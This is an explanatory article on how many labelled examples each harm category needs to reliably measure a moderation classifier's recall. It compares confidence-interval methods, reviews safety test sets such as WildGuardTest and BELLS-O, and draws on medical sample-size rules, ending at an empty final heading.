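# How many labelled examples per harm category are needed to evaluate a harm classifier

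## What a harm classifier's test set measures

A harm classifier is a model that labels a prompt, response, post or image as harmful or benign, and usually also labels the kind of harm. Social media platforms use these models to find posts that break their rules. AI companies use them to screen what users type and what chatbots answer, and people mostly call these classifiers guardrails or moderation filters. To find out how well a classifier works, a developer runs it on a test set, a collection of examples with trusted labels (typically from human annotators), and counts the mistakes.

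Many test sets contain very few examples of the rarer harms. A set of thousands of texts may include only thirty or forty examples of one harm, and a score computed on thirty examples can change a lot with a different thirty. The number needed depends on which score the developer reports and what the developer wants to claim with it.

### Harm categories

A harm category is a type of harmful content that a classifier or test set distinguishes from others, such as self-harm, hate speech or weapons. There is no standard list of categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI moderation classifier that predicts separately whether a text falls into each of eight categories. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses twelve. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*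 (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) merges nine earlier datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo, which has fifteen. The more categories a test set of a given size covers, the fewer examples it has per category on average.

Categories also overlap. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for the company's current moderation service, shows a sample output that flags the text "I want to kill them" for harassment, threatening harassment and hate. In GuardZoo, 35.17% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category. Mo and colleagues therefore treat the classifier's task as two steps, first deciding whether a text is safe or unsafe, then identifying its categories, of which there may be several.

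*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark that tried to avoid this overlap. Each prompt was written to fit only one category, so that none would count twice. The paper acknowledges that some prompts, such as those involving violent hate speech, still fit two. It also says the rule made the set less realistic, because much of the real concern about chemical and biological weapons involves terrorists, and the set has no prompts that combine the two.

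Overlap between categories makes a test set's examples harder to count. A text with two labels adds one to the count of each category, so the category counts can sum to more than the number of texts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), for example, uses a public OpenAI test set of 1,680 texts but scores each text-label pair as a separate instance, so it has more instances than texts.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a harmful post counts as caught when the classifier puts it in the wrong category, such as flagging a self-harm post as "violence". The two ways of scoring can give very different results. Qwen3Guard-8B, a fine-tuned classifier that Mo and colleagues tested, reaches an F1 (defined below) of 91% when it only has to separate safe from unsafe, but averages 71% across the categories. A claim about one category requires scoring by category, at least if the category determines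 what happens next, such as showing a crisis line.

### The confusion matrix for one category

Take a classifier for self-harm posts. It flags 90% of the posts that truly contain self-harm content and 1% of those that don't, and 1% of all posts contain such content. Suppose someone runs it on 10,000 posts from a natural sample, meaning a random sample of real traffic. On average the posts fall into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

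| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly self-harm | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Truly benign | 99 false positives (FP) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

"Benign" here only means free of self-harm. A racist post with no self-harm in it belongs in the second row.

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells:

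| Measure | What it is | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all examples that are truly harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 |
| Recall, or detection rate | share of truly harmful examples that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
| False positive rate | share of truly benign examples that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 99 / 9,900 = 0.01 |
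| Precision | share of flagged examples that are truly harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 189 ≈ 0.48 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 289 ≈ 0.62 |

Recall uses only the first row of the matrix, and the false positive rate uses only the second. Recall is therefore estimated from just the 100 harmful posts, and the 9,900 benign posts don't affect it. Precision and F1 use cells from both rows, so they change with the mix of harmful and benign examples even if the classifier doesn't change.

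Plain accuracy, the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The self-harm classifier scores 98.91%, slightly below the 99% that a program would score by never flagging anything. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when auditing their human annotators, because undesired examples were so rare that the agreement rate between annotator and auditor could be arbitrarily high. They switched to computing F1 for each category, using ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model predicted were probably undesired.

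*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* gives the confusion matrix counts for Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta that the benchmark used to score chatbot responses. Annotators checked 660 responses that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe and 660 that it had not. Of the flagged responses, 358 were unsafe and 302 were not. Of the others, 88 were unsafe and 572 were not. Precision was therefore 54%, and recall within these 1,320 responses was 80% (358 of 446).

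The recall figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers checked about one in 41 of the flagged responses but only about one in 808 of the rest. Each miss they found therefore represents far more responses than each catch does, so Llama Guard's recall over the full run of 560,170 responses must be well below 80%. How the examples in a confusion matrix were selected matters as much as how many there are.

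### Two kinds of imbalance

When people call a test set imbalanced they can mean either of two things.

One is the imbalance between harmful and benign examples, which is extreme in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, far below the 1% in the self-harm example. At that rate, 10,000 random prompts contain about four self-harm examples, and finding 100 requires labelling around 250,000 prompts. Hardly anyone does this. Builders of test sets write harmful examples, generate them with a language model or collect them from older datasets, so the share of harmful examples reflects their choices rather than how common the harm is.

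Safety datasets also cover harm categories unevenly. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into one common list of categories and found more than three times as many examples of fraud as of self-harm. The paper attributes the imbalance to some categories seeming more prevalent than others, so it doesn't reflect a decision that self-harm matters less.

A test set can be balanced across harm categories but not between harmful and benign examples, or the reverse. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 moderation systems on a set of user inputs with exactly 100 examples in each of eleven harm categories, plus 300 benign ones. The categories are even, but 79% of the set is harmful. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests image classifiers that must apply whichever content policy they receive with the image. One of its two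 evaluation tracks has 500 cases to block and 500 to pass, but its categories range from 37 cases to 386. Both datasets can fairly be described as balanced, so the word needs a note saying which balance is meant.

### How many examples current test sets hold

Some of the best-known safety test sets have very small categories. SORRY-Bench, which Xie and colleagues built in response to the skew they had found, has ten instructions in each of 44 categories. It tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not how well classifiers work, but it shows how few examples per category builders accept when they want many categories and equal coverage. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts for *SimpleSafetyTests*, 20 in each of five harm areas. They too were testing chatbots, but they also used the chatbots' answers to score five safety filters.

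WildGuardTest is a common choice among test sets made for classifiers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) published it with a breakdown by category, which many papers leave out. For images, *SafeVision* (2025) includes the test set VisionHarm-T, where the differences between categories are much larger.

| Test set | Source | Harm categories | Examples per category | Benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
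| SORRY-Bench (chatbot refusals) | Xie and colleagues | 44 | 10 each | none |
| SimpleSafetyTests (chatbot safety) | Vidgen and colleagues | 5 | 20 each | none |
| BELLS-O, input set | Waibl and colleagues | 11 | 100 each | 300 |
| PolicyShiftBench, Adaptive track | Song and colleagues | 7 | 37 to 386, block and pass cases together | 500 pass cases, included in the category counts |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Rao and colleagues | 13, plus "other harms" | 31 (copyright) to 81 (private information); 98 in "other harms" | 945 |
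| VisionHarm-T, test images | *SafeVision* | 9 | 15 (self-harm) to 1,155 (weapons and substance abuse) | 849 |

Some of these figures need qualification. The 37 cases in the smallest PolicyShiftBench category (intellectual property and brand safety) include images that the classifier should let through, so recall in that category is measured on fewer than 37 cases. Rao and colleagues describe the WildGuardTest subcategories as evenly distributed, but they range from 31 to 81 prompts, with 40 for violence and 41 for hate speech. Another table in their paper gives 810 harmful and 946 benign prompts, while the category breakdown adds up to 754 and 945. WildGuardTest also has no specific self-harm category; the closest covers mental health and over-reliance on chatbots and has 47 prompts.

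Test sets with no benign examples can measure only recall. Rao and colleagues include the 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts among their classifier benchmarks, and a classifier that flagged every input would get a perfect score on them.

Researchers disagree about when a category is too small to report. Vidgen and colleagues report the percentage of unsafe responses for each chatbot in each harm area, based on 20 prompts, so a single response changes the figure by five percentage points. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* checks Llama Guard on between 71 and 130 flagged responses per category, plus as many unflagged ones, but reports only the overall result on the grounds that the set is too small to break down by category.

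### Three meanings of "stable"

A developer who asks how many examples are enough usually wants a stable result. If the developer drew a second test set of the same size from the same source and ran the same classifiers on it, the scores would differ a little. Whether that is a problem depends on which of three things the developer needs to stay the same.

The first is the estimate itself. A confidence interval is a range computed so that a stated share of such ranges, usually 95%, contains the true value. Its half-width is the "plus or minus" figure. A result is stable in this sense if the half-width is no larger than a value chosen in advance, such as five percentage points. Small categories give unstable estimates. On ten harmful examples, as in a SORRY-Bench category, the self-harm classifier with its true recall of 0.90 would get a perfect score about 35% of the time and score 0.70 or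 lower about 7% of the time. The half-width for recall depends on the number of harmful examples in the category, while the half-width for the false positive rate depends on the number of benign ones. Halving the half-width takes roughly four times as many examples of the relevant kind.

A buyer choosing between classifiers may only need to rank them correctly, not measure each one's recall exactly. The number of examples this takes depends mostly on how far apart the classifiers are. Suppose one has a true recall of 0.90 and a rival has 0.80. On 20 harmful examples, the rival would tie with or beat the better classifier about a quarter of the time, if the two make their mistakes independently. If the rival's recall were 0.40, 20 examples would almost always rank the pair correctly, even though both confidence intervals would be very wide. Good systems are often close together. Waibl and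 colleagues tested specialised classifiers and general-purpose language models on content moderation, and the best of both types detected between 93% and 96% of harmful content, with no significant difference between the two groups.

The third thing a test set measures is whether recall meets a bar set by a company or a regulator. The number of examples needed depends on how far the true recall is from that bar. The self-harm classifier has a true recall of 0.90, so with a bar of 0.80 it passes a test of 20 harmful examples about 96% of the time, and even a category the size of those in SimpleSafetyTests nearly always gives the same verdict. With a bar of 0.90 it passes about 68% of the time, and a larger test only brings that figure closer to 50%, because the bar equals the true recall. With a bar of 0.88, a large enough test would give a reliable verdict, but it would need far more examples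 than with a bar of 0.80.

When the passing threshold is strict, a single example can change the result even on a large test set. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, a chatbot is graded "low risk" in a category if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. The suicide and self-harm category has 1,810 prompts, so one unsafe response (0.06%) is within the limit and two (0.11%) exceed it. Llama Guard labels the responses as safe or unsafe, and annotators found that 302 of the 660 flags they checked were wrong.

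## How many harmful examples a recall estimate needs

A developer needs about 140 self-harm posts to measure the self-harm classifier's recall to within five percentage points. This figure comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. Here, each self-harm post in the test set is a try, and a success is a post the classifier flags.

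### The sample size formula

If the true recall is p and the test set holds n harmful examples, the number the classifier catches has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Measured recall is that number divided by n, so its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.90 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03.

Unless n is small or p is close to 0 or 1, the binomial distribution looks much like the bell curve of the normal distribution, where 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The half-width d of a 95% confidence interval is then about 1.96 standard errors. Writing z for the 1.96 (other confidence levels have other values) and solving d = z√(p(1 − p)/n) for n gives

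n ≈ z² p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 ≈ 138.3, so 139 examples after rounding up.

The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the interval's half-width, so narrow intervals need many more examples. At a recall of 0.90, an interval of ten points either way takes 35 examples, and one of 2.5 points takes 554. The number is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is recall. This product is largest at 0.5, so above that point a classifier with higher recall needs fewer examples. At five points either way, a recall of 0.95 takes 73 examples and a recall of 0.80 takes 246. Dropping to 90% confidence cuts each figure by about 30%, while 99% confidence raises it by nearly three quarters.

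These figures count only the harmful examples in the one category. The formula assumes the examples are independent, so thirty rewordings of one post don't count as thirty independent examples.

### From harmful examples to posts to label

If annotators have to find the harmful examples in a natural sample, the developer divides n by the prevalence to get the sample size. Medical researchers do the same when they plan studies of diagnostic tests, where recall is called sensitivity. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, credit the combined formula, z² p(1 − p) / (d² × prevalence), to a 1996 paper by Buderer. For the self-harm classifier, with a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives about 13,830 random posts. At 0.04%, the rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in user prompts, it gives about 346,000.

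These totals yield enough harmful examples only on average. The number of self-harm posts varies between random samples, and a sample of 13,830 posts will contain fewer than 139 self-harm posts about half the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance of getting at least 139 would need to label around 16,000 posts.

A test set with many categories needs this calculation for each category, because a sample size based on the average prevalence gives too few positive examples of the rare ones. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a study that had this problem with a test for many respiratory infections. The planners assumed a sensitivity of 90%, a half-width of five points and an average prevalence of 10%, which gives 1,383 participants. Only about 14 of them would have an infection with a prevalence of 1%. The protocol therefore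 allowed the researchers to add archived and artificially prepared specimens for the rare infections.

Builders of harm test sets avoid the labelling in a similar way, by writing or collecting their harmful examples. But the recall they measure is for those examples, which may be easier or harder to catch than the harmful posts in real traffic.

### Four ways to compute the interval

The formula is for planning the test. Once the classifier has caught x of n harmful examples in the test, the developer needs an interval around x/n. Four methods of calculating it are common.

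The Wald interval is the textbook one. It is the planning calculation in reverse, with measured recall in place of the unknown true recall:

x/n ± z√((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n)

The Wilson interval takes each possible value of the true recall in turn and computes the standard error from that value instead of from the measured one. It keeps every value that lies within z standard errors of the measured recall. Solving for the two end points gives

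(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

Since z² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the recall you would get by adding two caught examples and two missed ones. This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large.

Agresti and Coull based a simpler method on that observation. It adds two catches and two misses to the real counts, then computes the Wald interval from the new totals.

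The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the recall at which a classifier would have a 2.5% chance of catching x or more of the harmful examples, and its upper limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching x or fewer. Statisticians call the interval "exact" because its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true recall, never falls below 95%, whatever the true recall is.

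The table gives the 95% intervals for three results:

| Method | 8 of 10 caught | 90 of 100 caught | 10 of 10 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55% to 105% | 84% to 96% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 83% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| Agresti-Coull | 48% to 95% | 82% to 95% | 67% to 104% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 44% to 97% | 82% to 95% | 69% to 100% |

Catching 8 of 10 says very little about a classifier. By the Wilson interval it may miss half of all self-harm posts or one in seventeen. With 90 of 100 the four methods nearly agree, and the choice between them hardly matters. With 10 of 10 they disagree badly, and the Wald interval has no width at all. (Recall can't exceed 100%, so people who use the Wald or Agresti-Coull interval cut it off there.)

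### Why the Wald interval fails near 100%

The Wald method estimates the standard error from the measured recall. When measured recall is 100%, the term (1 − x/n) is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Wald interval therefore excludes the true recall of 0.90 in the 35% of cases where the self-harm classifier catches all ten posts. Its coverage at this sample size is 65%, compared with 93% for Wilson and Agresti-Coull and 99% for Clopper-Pearson.

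The Wald interval has a milder form of the same fault when the score isn't perfect. If the sample happens to contain easy examples, measured recall is too high and the estimated standard error is too small, so the interval is narrowest when recall is overestimated. With 100 harmful examples and a true recall of 0.90, the interval lies entirely above 0.90 about 5.8% of the time and entirely below it about 1% of the time. When the interval misses the true recall, it therefore usually makes the classifier look better than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a safety claim.

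Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic over a much wider range of conditions than people had thought, and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe can't be trusted. They recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which performs about as well, for small n, and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger n.

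The Wald interval, which uses a normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), is still the default in much work on language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 examples). The nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 examples, and less often with smaller test sets. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size, as did Bayesian intervals that start by assuming every success rate is equally likely.

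A gap of 2.5 points at 100 examples is modest, and the average includes success rates of 10% or 50%, which are too low for a harm classifier. Bowyer and colleagues also ran the simulation with the true rate fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, using 3,000 test sets for each, and saw much the same pattern. They found zero-width intervals in real results too. On a 20-question benchmark of tool use, some language models had intervals of zero width, and others had intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%.

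A second simulation is closer to the conditions of a harm classifier. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) examined text classifiers in the social sciences, which also tend to have high recall and few positive examples. It set the true rate at six values from 0.5 to 0.95 and varied the number of examples from 10 to 250. Wald coverage was often below 90% when the true rate was high and there were fewer than 50 examples. At a true recall of 0.95, coverage was 66% with 20 examples and 40.1% with 10.

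The 40.1% can be calculated without a simulation. A classifier with a recall of 0.95 catches all ten harmful examples about 60% of the time, and the interval is then a single point at 100%, which excludes the true recall.

Anglin found that the basic bootstrap does no better, with coverage of 66% and 38.1% in the same two cases. This method builds many new test sets by drawing examples from the original with replacement, then uses the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. If the original contains no misses, the redrawn sets contain none either, so this interval also has zero width.

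The other three methods performed well. Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 examples and a true rate of 0.95. Agresti-Coull never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper-Pearson stayed at about 95% or higher. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple, while Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval. The differences are small enough that a developer can use whichever is most convenient. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson in a line of code.

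Opinions differ more on Clopper-Pearson. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians have often judged exact intervals too conservative, because they are wide and their real coverage is often well above the nominal level. Bowyer and colleagues agree. A regulator might still reasonably want the guarantee that coverage never falls below the nominal level, and the extra width it requires is modest.

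### Required sizes with better intervals

Since the planning formula comes from the Wald interval, it inherits some of the same trouble. Anglin computed how many examples the Agresti-Coull interval needs. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, did so for Clopper-Pearson, for medical tests. Bujang gives the total number of patients at each prevalence, such as 3,160 at a prevalence of 5% for a sensitivity of 0.90 and a half-width of five points. Multiplying by the prevalence gives the number of patients with the disease, here 158, which corresponds to the number of harmful examples. All the figures below are for 95% confidence:

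| True recall | Half-width | Formula | Agresti-Coull (Anglin) | Clopper-Pearson (Bujang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 62 | 61 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 246 | 245 | 264 |
| 0.80 | 0.025 | 984 | 983 | 1,022 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 35 | 40 | 44 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 139 | 145 | 158 |
| 0.90 | 0.025 | 554 | 562 | 593 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 19 | 31 | not given |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 73 | 93 | 94 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 292 | 314 | 334 |

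*G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, gives the same 264, 158 and 94 cases for a half-width of five points.

At a recall of 0.80, the formula works as well as Anglin's table. At 0.95 it gives too few examples, and for a half-width of ten points it gives far too few, 19 where Agresti-Coull needs 31. The formula assumes a symmetric interval, which in this case would extend to 105%. Malhotra and Indrayan tell planners to keep expected recall plus half-width at or below 1.

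To estimate the self-harm classifier's recall with a half-width of five percentage points, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees coverage, needs 13 more harmful examples than Agresti-Coull. A developer could write those in an afternoon, but annotators searching random traffic with a prevalence of 1% would have to label about 1,300 more posts to find them.

Commonly used test sets are too small. No category in WildGuardTest or BELLS-O has 145 harmful examples. The specific categories of WildGuardTest have between 31 and 81 prompts. For a classifier with a recall of 0.90, the confidence interval's half-width would range from roughly 12 points for the smallest of these categories to 7 points for the largest.

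### When the classifier misses nothing

Small categories often produce perfect scores, and a perfect score is easy to over-read. Let m be the true miss rate, which is one minus recall. The chance of catching all n examples is then (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for larger n the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

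| Harmful examples, all caught | Upper limit on miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using 3/n only for n above 30. For smaller n, the exact expression is easy enough to compute.

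The rule gives a one-sided limit, with a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above it. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of this, so its upper limit is closer to 3.7/n. The earlier table used the two-sided interval, so ten out of ten gave a lower limit of 69% for recall there and gives 74% here.

The same rule gives the number of harmful examples a classifier must catch without a miss to support a claim about its recall. Showing a recall above 0.90 takes 29 examples, above 0.95 takes 59, and above 0.99 takes 299. The first two are smaller than the 145 needed for a half-width of five points, but the test is likely to succeed only if the classifier's true recall is far above the claimed value. A classifier with a true recall of 0.95 has just a 23% chance of catching all 29 examples needed to show a recall above 0.90.

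Some statisticians object to reporting such limits at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" when the numerator is zero, meaning that no events, such as misses, were observed. The paper recommends using whatever is already known to set the prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the miss rate before seeing the data. It also warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

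Suppose a classifier has missed none of 10 self-harm posts and 30 of 200 hate posts (15%). The upper limits on the miss rates are 26% for self-harm and about 20% for hate, so a manager who goes by them would assign extra human reviewers to self-harm, even though all the observed misses were hate posts.

Using a prior meant to assume nothing doesn't solve this, because different priors of this kind give different estimates. If a classifier catches ten out of ten harmful examples, a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely gives an expected miss rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.5%. An informative prior might draw on the same classifier's recall in similar categories. Bowyer and colleagues grant that informative priors can narrow the error bars, but warn that the choice may be arbitrary and can bias the result. The upper limit seems the better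 choice for a published claim about recall, because readers can accept it without sharing anyone's prior. The objection is right when the estimate is used to decide where to put reviewers.

### Planning without knowing the recall

The sample size formula needs the true recall as an input, and the developer is running the test because nobody knows it.

Guessing recall too high is the more serious mistake, because it leaves the developer with too few harmful examples. Suppose a developer hopes for a recall of 0.95 and collects 93 harmful examples, enough for a confidence interval of five points either way. If the true recall is 0.80, the interval will be about eight points either way. Bujang considers it likely that a study will fall short of the hoped-for value, and encourages researchers who hope for 0.95 to recruit more patients, so that the study can still support a claim of at least 0.80.

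One remedy is to plan for the plausible recall that requires the most examples. The product p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so 385 harmful examples are enough for a half-width of five points whatever the recall turns out to be. A developer who is confident that recall is at least 0.80 needs only 246. If recall turns out to be 0.90, the extra examples narrow the half-width to less than four points.

The other remedy is a pilot, a small first test that supplies the planning value, but its result is noisy too. If the classifier catches 19 of 20 harmful posts, the Wilson interval for recall runs from 76% to 99%. Planning on the measured 95% requires 93 examples, while planning on 76% requires about 280. Planning on the lower end of the interval is safer because it is the worst plausible recall.

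Some researchers take the planning value from earlier publications instead. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program* tested a system that judges from endoscope images how deep an early stomach cancer goes. Previous studies had reported sensitivities between 70% and 87%, and the researchers planned on 85%. They calculated that 68 cancers of the shallower type would put the lower end of the Wilson interval above 75%. To reach that, the system would have to catch at least 58 of the 68. The chance of this is only a little over half if the true sensitivity is 85%, and about one in six if it is 80%. The researchers eventually aimed for 136 cases, partly to make the result more robust.

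Clearing a bar reliably takes a calculation that allows for bad luck. *The Validation of Deep Learning-Based Grading Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* shows one for software that detects an eye disease. A pre-test had suggested a sensitivity of 89%, and the researchers wanted to show that it was above 85%. Their formula is

n = [z√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z′√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − p₀)²

where p₀ is the bar, p is the expected recall, and z′ sets the chance of success. With z′ = 0.84, which stands for an 80% chance, they needed 580 people with the disease.

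The self-harm classifier has a true recall of 0.90. The same formula gives 108 harmful examples to show that its recall is above 0.80, 363 to show that it is above 0.85, and 1,978 to show that it is above 0.88. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 1,978 harmful examples means labelling nearly 200,000 random posts.

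## Whether a fixed minimum per category can be justified

Evaluating the self-harm classifier takes between 108 and 1,978 harmful examples, depending on the minimum recall it must meet. People who build test sets would prefer to use the same number for every category, and 100 is an obvious candidate because BELLS-O already uses it. Medicine has had a rule of 100 for more than twenty years, and statisticians have tested it thoroughly.

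### The rule of 100 events

The medical rule applies to prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. Before doctors rely on a model, researchers should test it on patients whose data was not used to build it. Patients who have or develop the disease count as events, and the rest count as non-events. When the disease is rare, events are scarce in the data, as harmful posts are in real traffic.

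The usual measure of such a model is the c statistic, the probability that a patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Machine learning researchers call this the area under the ROC curve.

Small studies can make performance look much more certain than it is. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) cites a study with a single event that reported a c statistic of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The Wald interval for recall also has zero width when a classifier misses none of the harmful examples in a test set, however few there are.

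Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, describe the origin of the 100-event minimum. Harrell and colleagues suggested at least 100 events, and Vergouwe and colleagues recommended at least 100 events and 100 non-events. Vergouwe's group calculated the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in performance, such as 0.1 in the c statistic. Detecting a smaller difference would have required more patients, so their minimum of 100 depends on the difference they chose.

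Collins and colleagues tested the number by resampling. They applied six published models, three for women and three for men, to the records of over 2 million British patients. The models predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. They treated each model's performance on the full dataset as its true performance. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, keeping the share of events the same as in the full data.

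With 50 events, the average c statistic was within 0.1% of the true value, but single samples varied a good deal. For one of the models, over 80% of samples with 100 events gave a c statistic within 5% of the true value, and over 60% came within 2.5%. The 95% confidence intervals for the c statistic reached their nominal coverage only at around 200 events. Collins and colleagues therefore advised at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

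However, 100 events is not a natural threshold. The intervals narrowed steeply up to somewhere between 50 and 100 events and more slowly after that, as any quantity does when it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Some faults also took far more data to find. One model overestimated the risk of its highest-risk patients, and even samples with 1,000 events didn't show the full extent of the error.

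### Simulations that count against the rule

*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, including Collins, 2021) tested the rule on simulated patients, varying how common the outcome was and how widely the predicted risks were spread. When half of the patients had the outcome, 100 events and 100 non-events gave an interval for the c statistic that was 0.14 wide on average, even with the widest spread of risks tested. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 took at least 700 events.

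The worked example is a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot found in about 22% of the patients in question. With 100 events, which means 461 patients, the interval for the c statistic is 0.09 wide, which is narrow enough for most purposes. But 100 events are too few to measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, precisely. Researchers often summarise calibration by the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 for one whose predictions are too extreme. The interval for the slope is 0.46 wide, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily look like a poor one.

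Snell and colleagues then calculated how many events would give the interval widths they wanted. An interval 0.1 wide for the c statistic requires 85 events, and one 0.2 wide for the calibration slope requires 531. For this model, a fixed minimum of 100 events is slightly more than necessary for the c statistic but less than a fifth of the number required for the calibration slope.

### A separate calculation for each measure

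Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size instead of using the rule. The researcher chooses the measures that matter and how wide the confidence interval for each can be. The researcher then estimates values such as the share of patients with the outcome and the model's likely performance, usually from the study that developed the model or from a pilot. A formula gives a sample size for each measure, and the study uses the largest.

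They applied it to a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. The number of events required ranged from 16, for a measure that weighs correctly identified patients against false alarms, to 408, for the calibration slope. To meet every requirement, the study would need 408 events, or 949 patients.

Pavlou and colleagues derived formulas that need very few inputs. For the c statistic, the number of patients is

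n = [C − 2T(Φ⁻¹(C), 1/√3) − C²] / [p(1 − p) × SE²]

where C is the expected c statistic, p is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the target standard error. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and T is a function that standard software computes, called Owen's T. With C = 0.72, p = 0.10 and a standard error of 0.025, the formula gives about 1,130 patients, of whom 113 have the outcome.

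The table shows how many events are needed in four cases, with the target width of the 95% interval in brackets. The last column covers measures that compare the total number of events with the number the model predicted. In the two cases from Pavlou and colleagues, 10% of patients have the outcome.

| Model | c statistic | Calibration slope | Total events against prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombosis (Snell and colleagues) | 85 (0.1) | 531 (0.2) | 302 (0.2) |
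| Covid-19 (Riley and colleagues) | 149 (0.1) | 408 (0.3) | 182 (0.22) |
| Weak model, C = 0.64 (Pavlou and colleagues) | 134 (0.1) | 202 (0.6) | 51 (0.6) |
| Strong model, C = 0.80 (Pavlou and colleagues) | 84 (0.1) | 51 (0.6) | 58 (0.6) |

Even in the first column, where the target stays the same, the requirement varies from 84 to 149. The measure with the highest requirement also changes, from the calibration slope for the first three models to the c statistic for the last.

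An interval width is much easier to argue about than a sample size. A company that runs a moderation service can tell whether an error of ten points in recall would matter to it, but probably has no opinion on whether 100 examples is a lot. Somebody still has to choose the width, and Riley and colleagues admit that the choice is subjective, so a defender of the old rule could call it arbitrary too. In the covid-19 example, narrowing the interval for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the requirement from 408 events to 918, for what they consider a small improvement.

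### What carries over to harm classifiers

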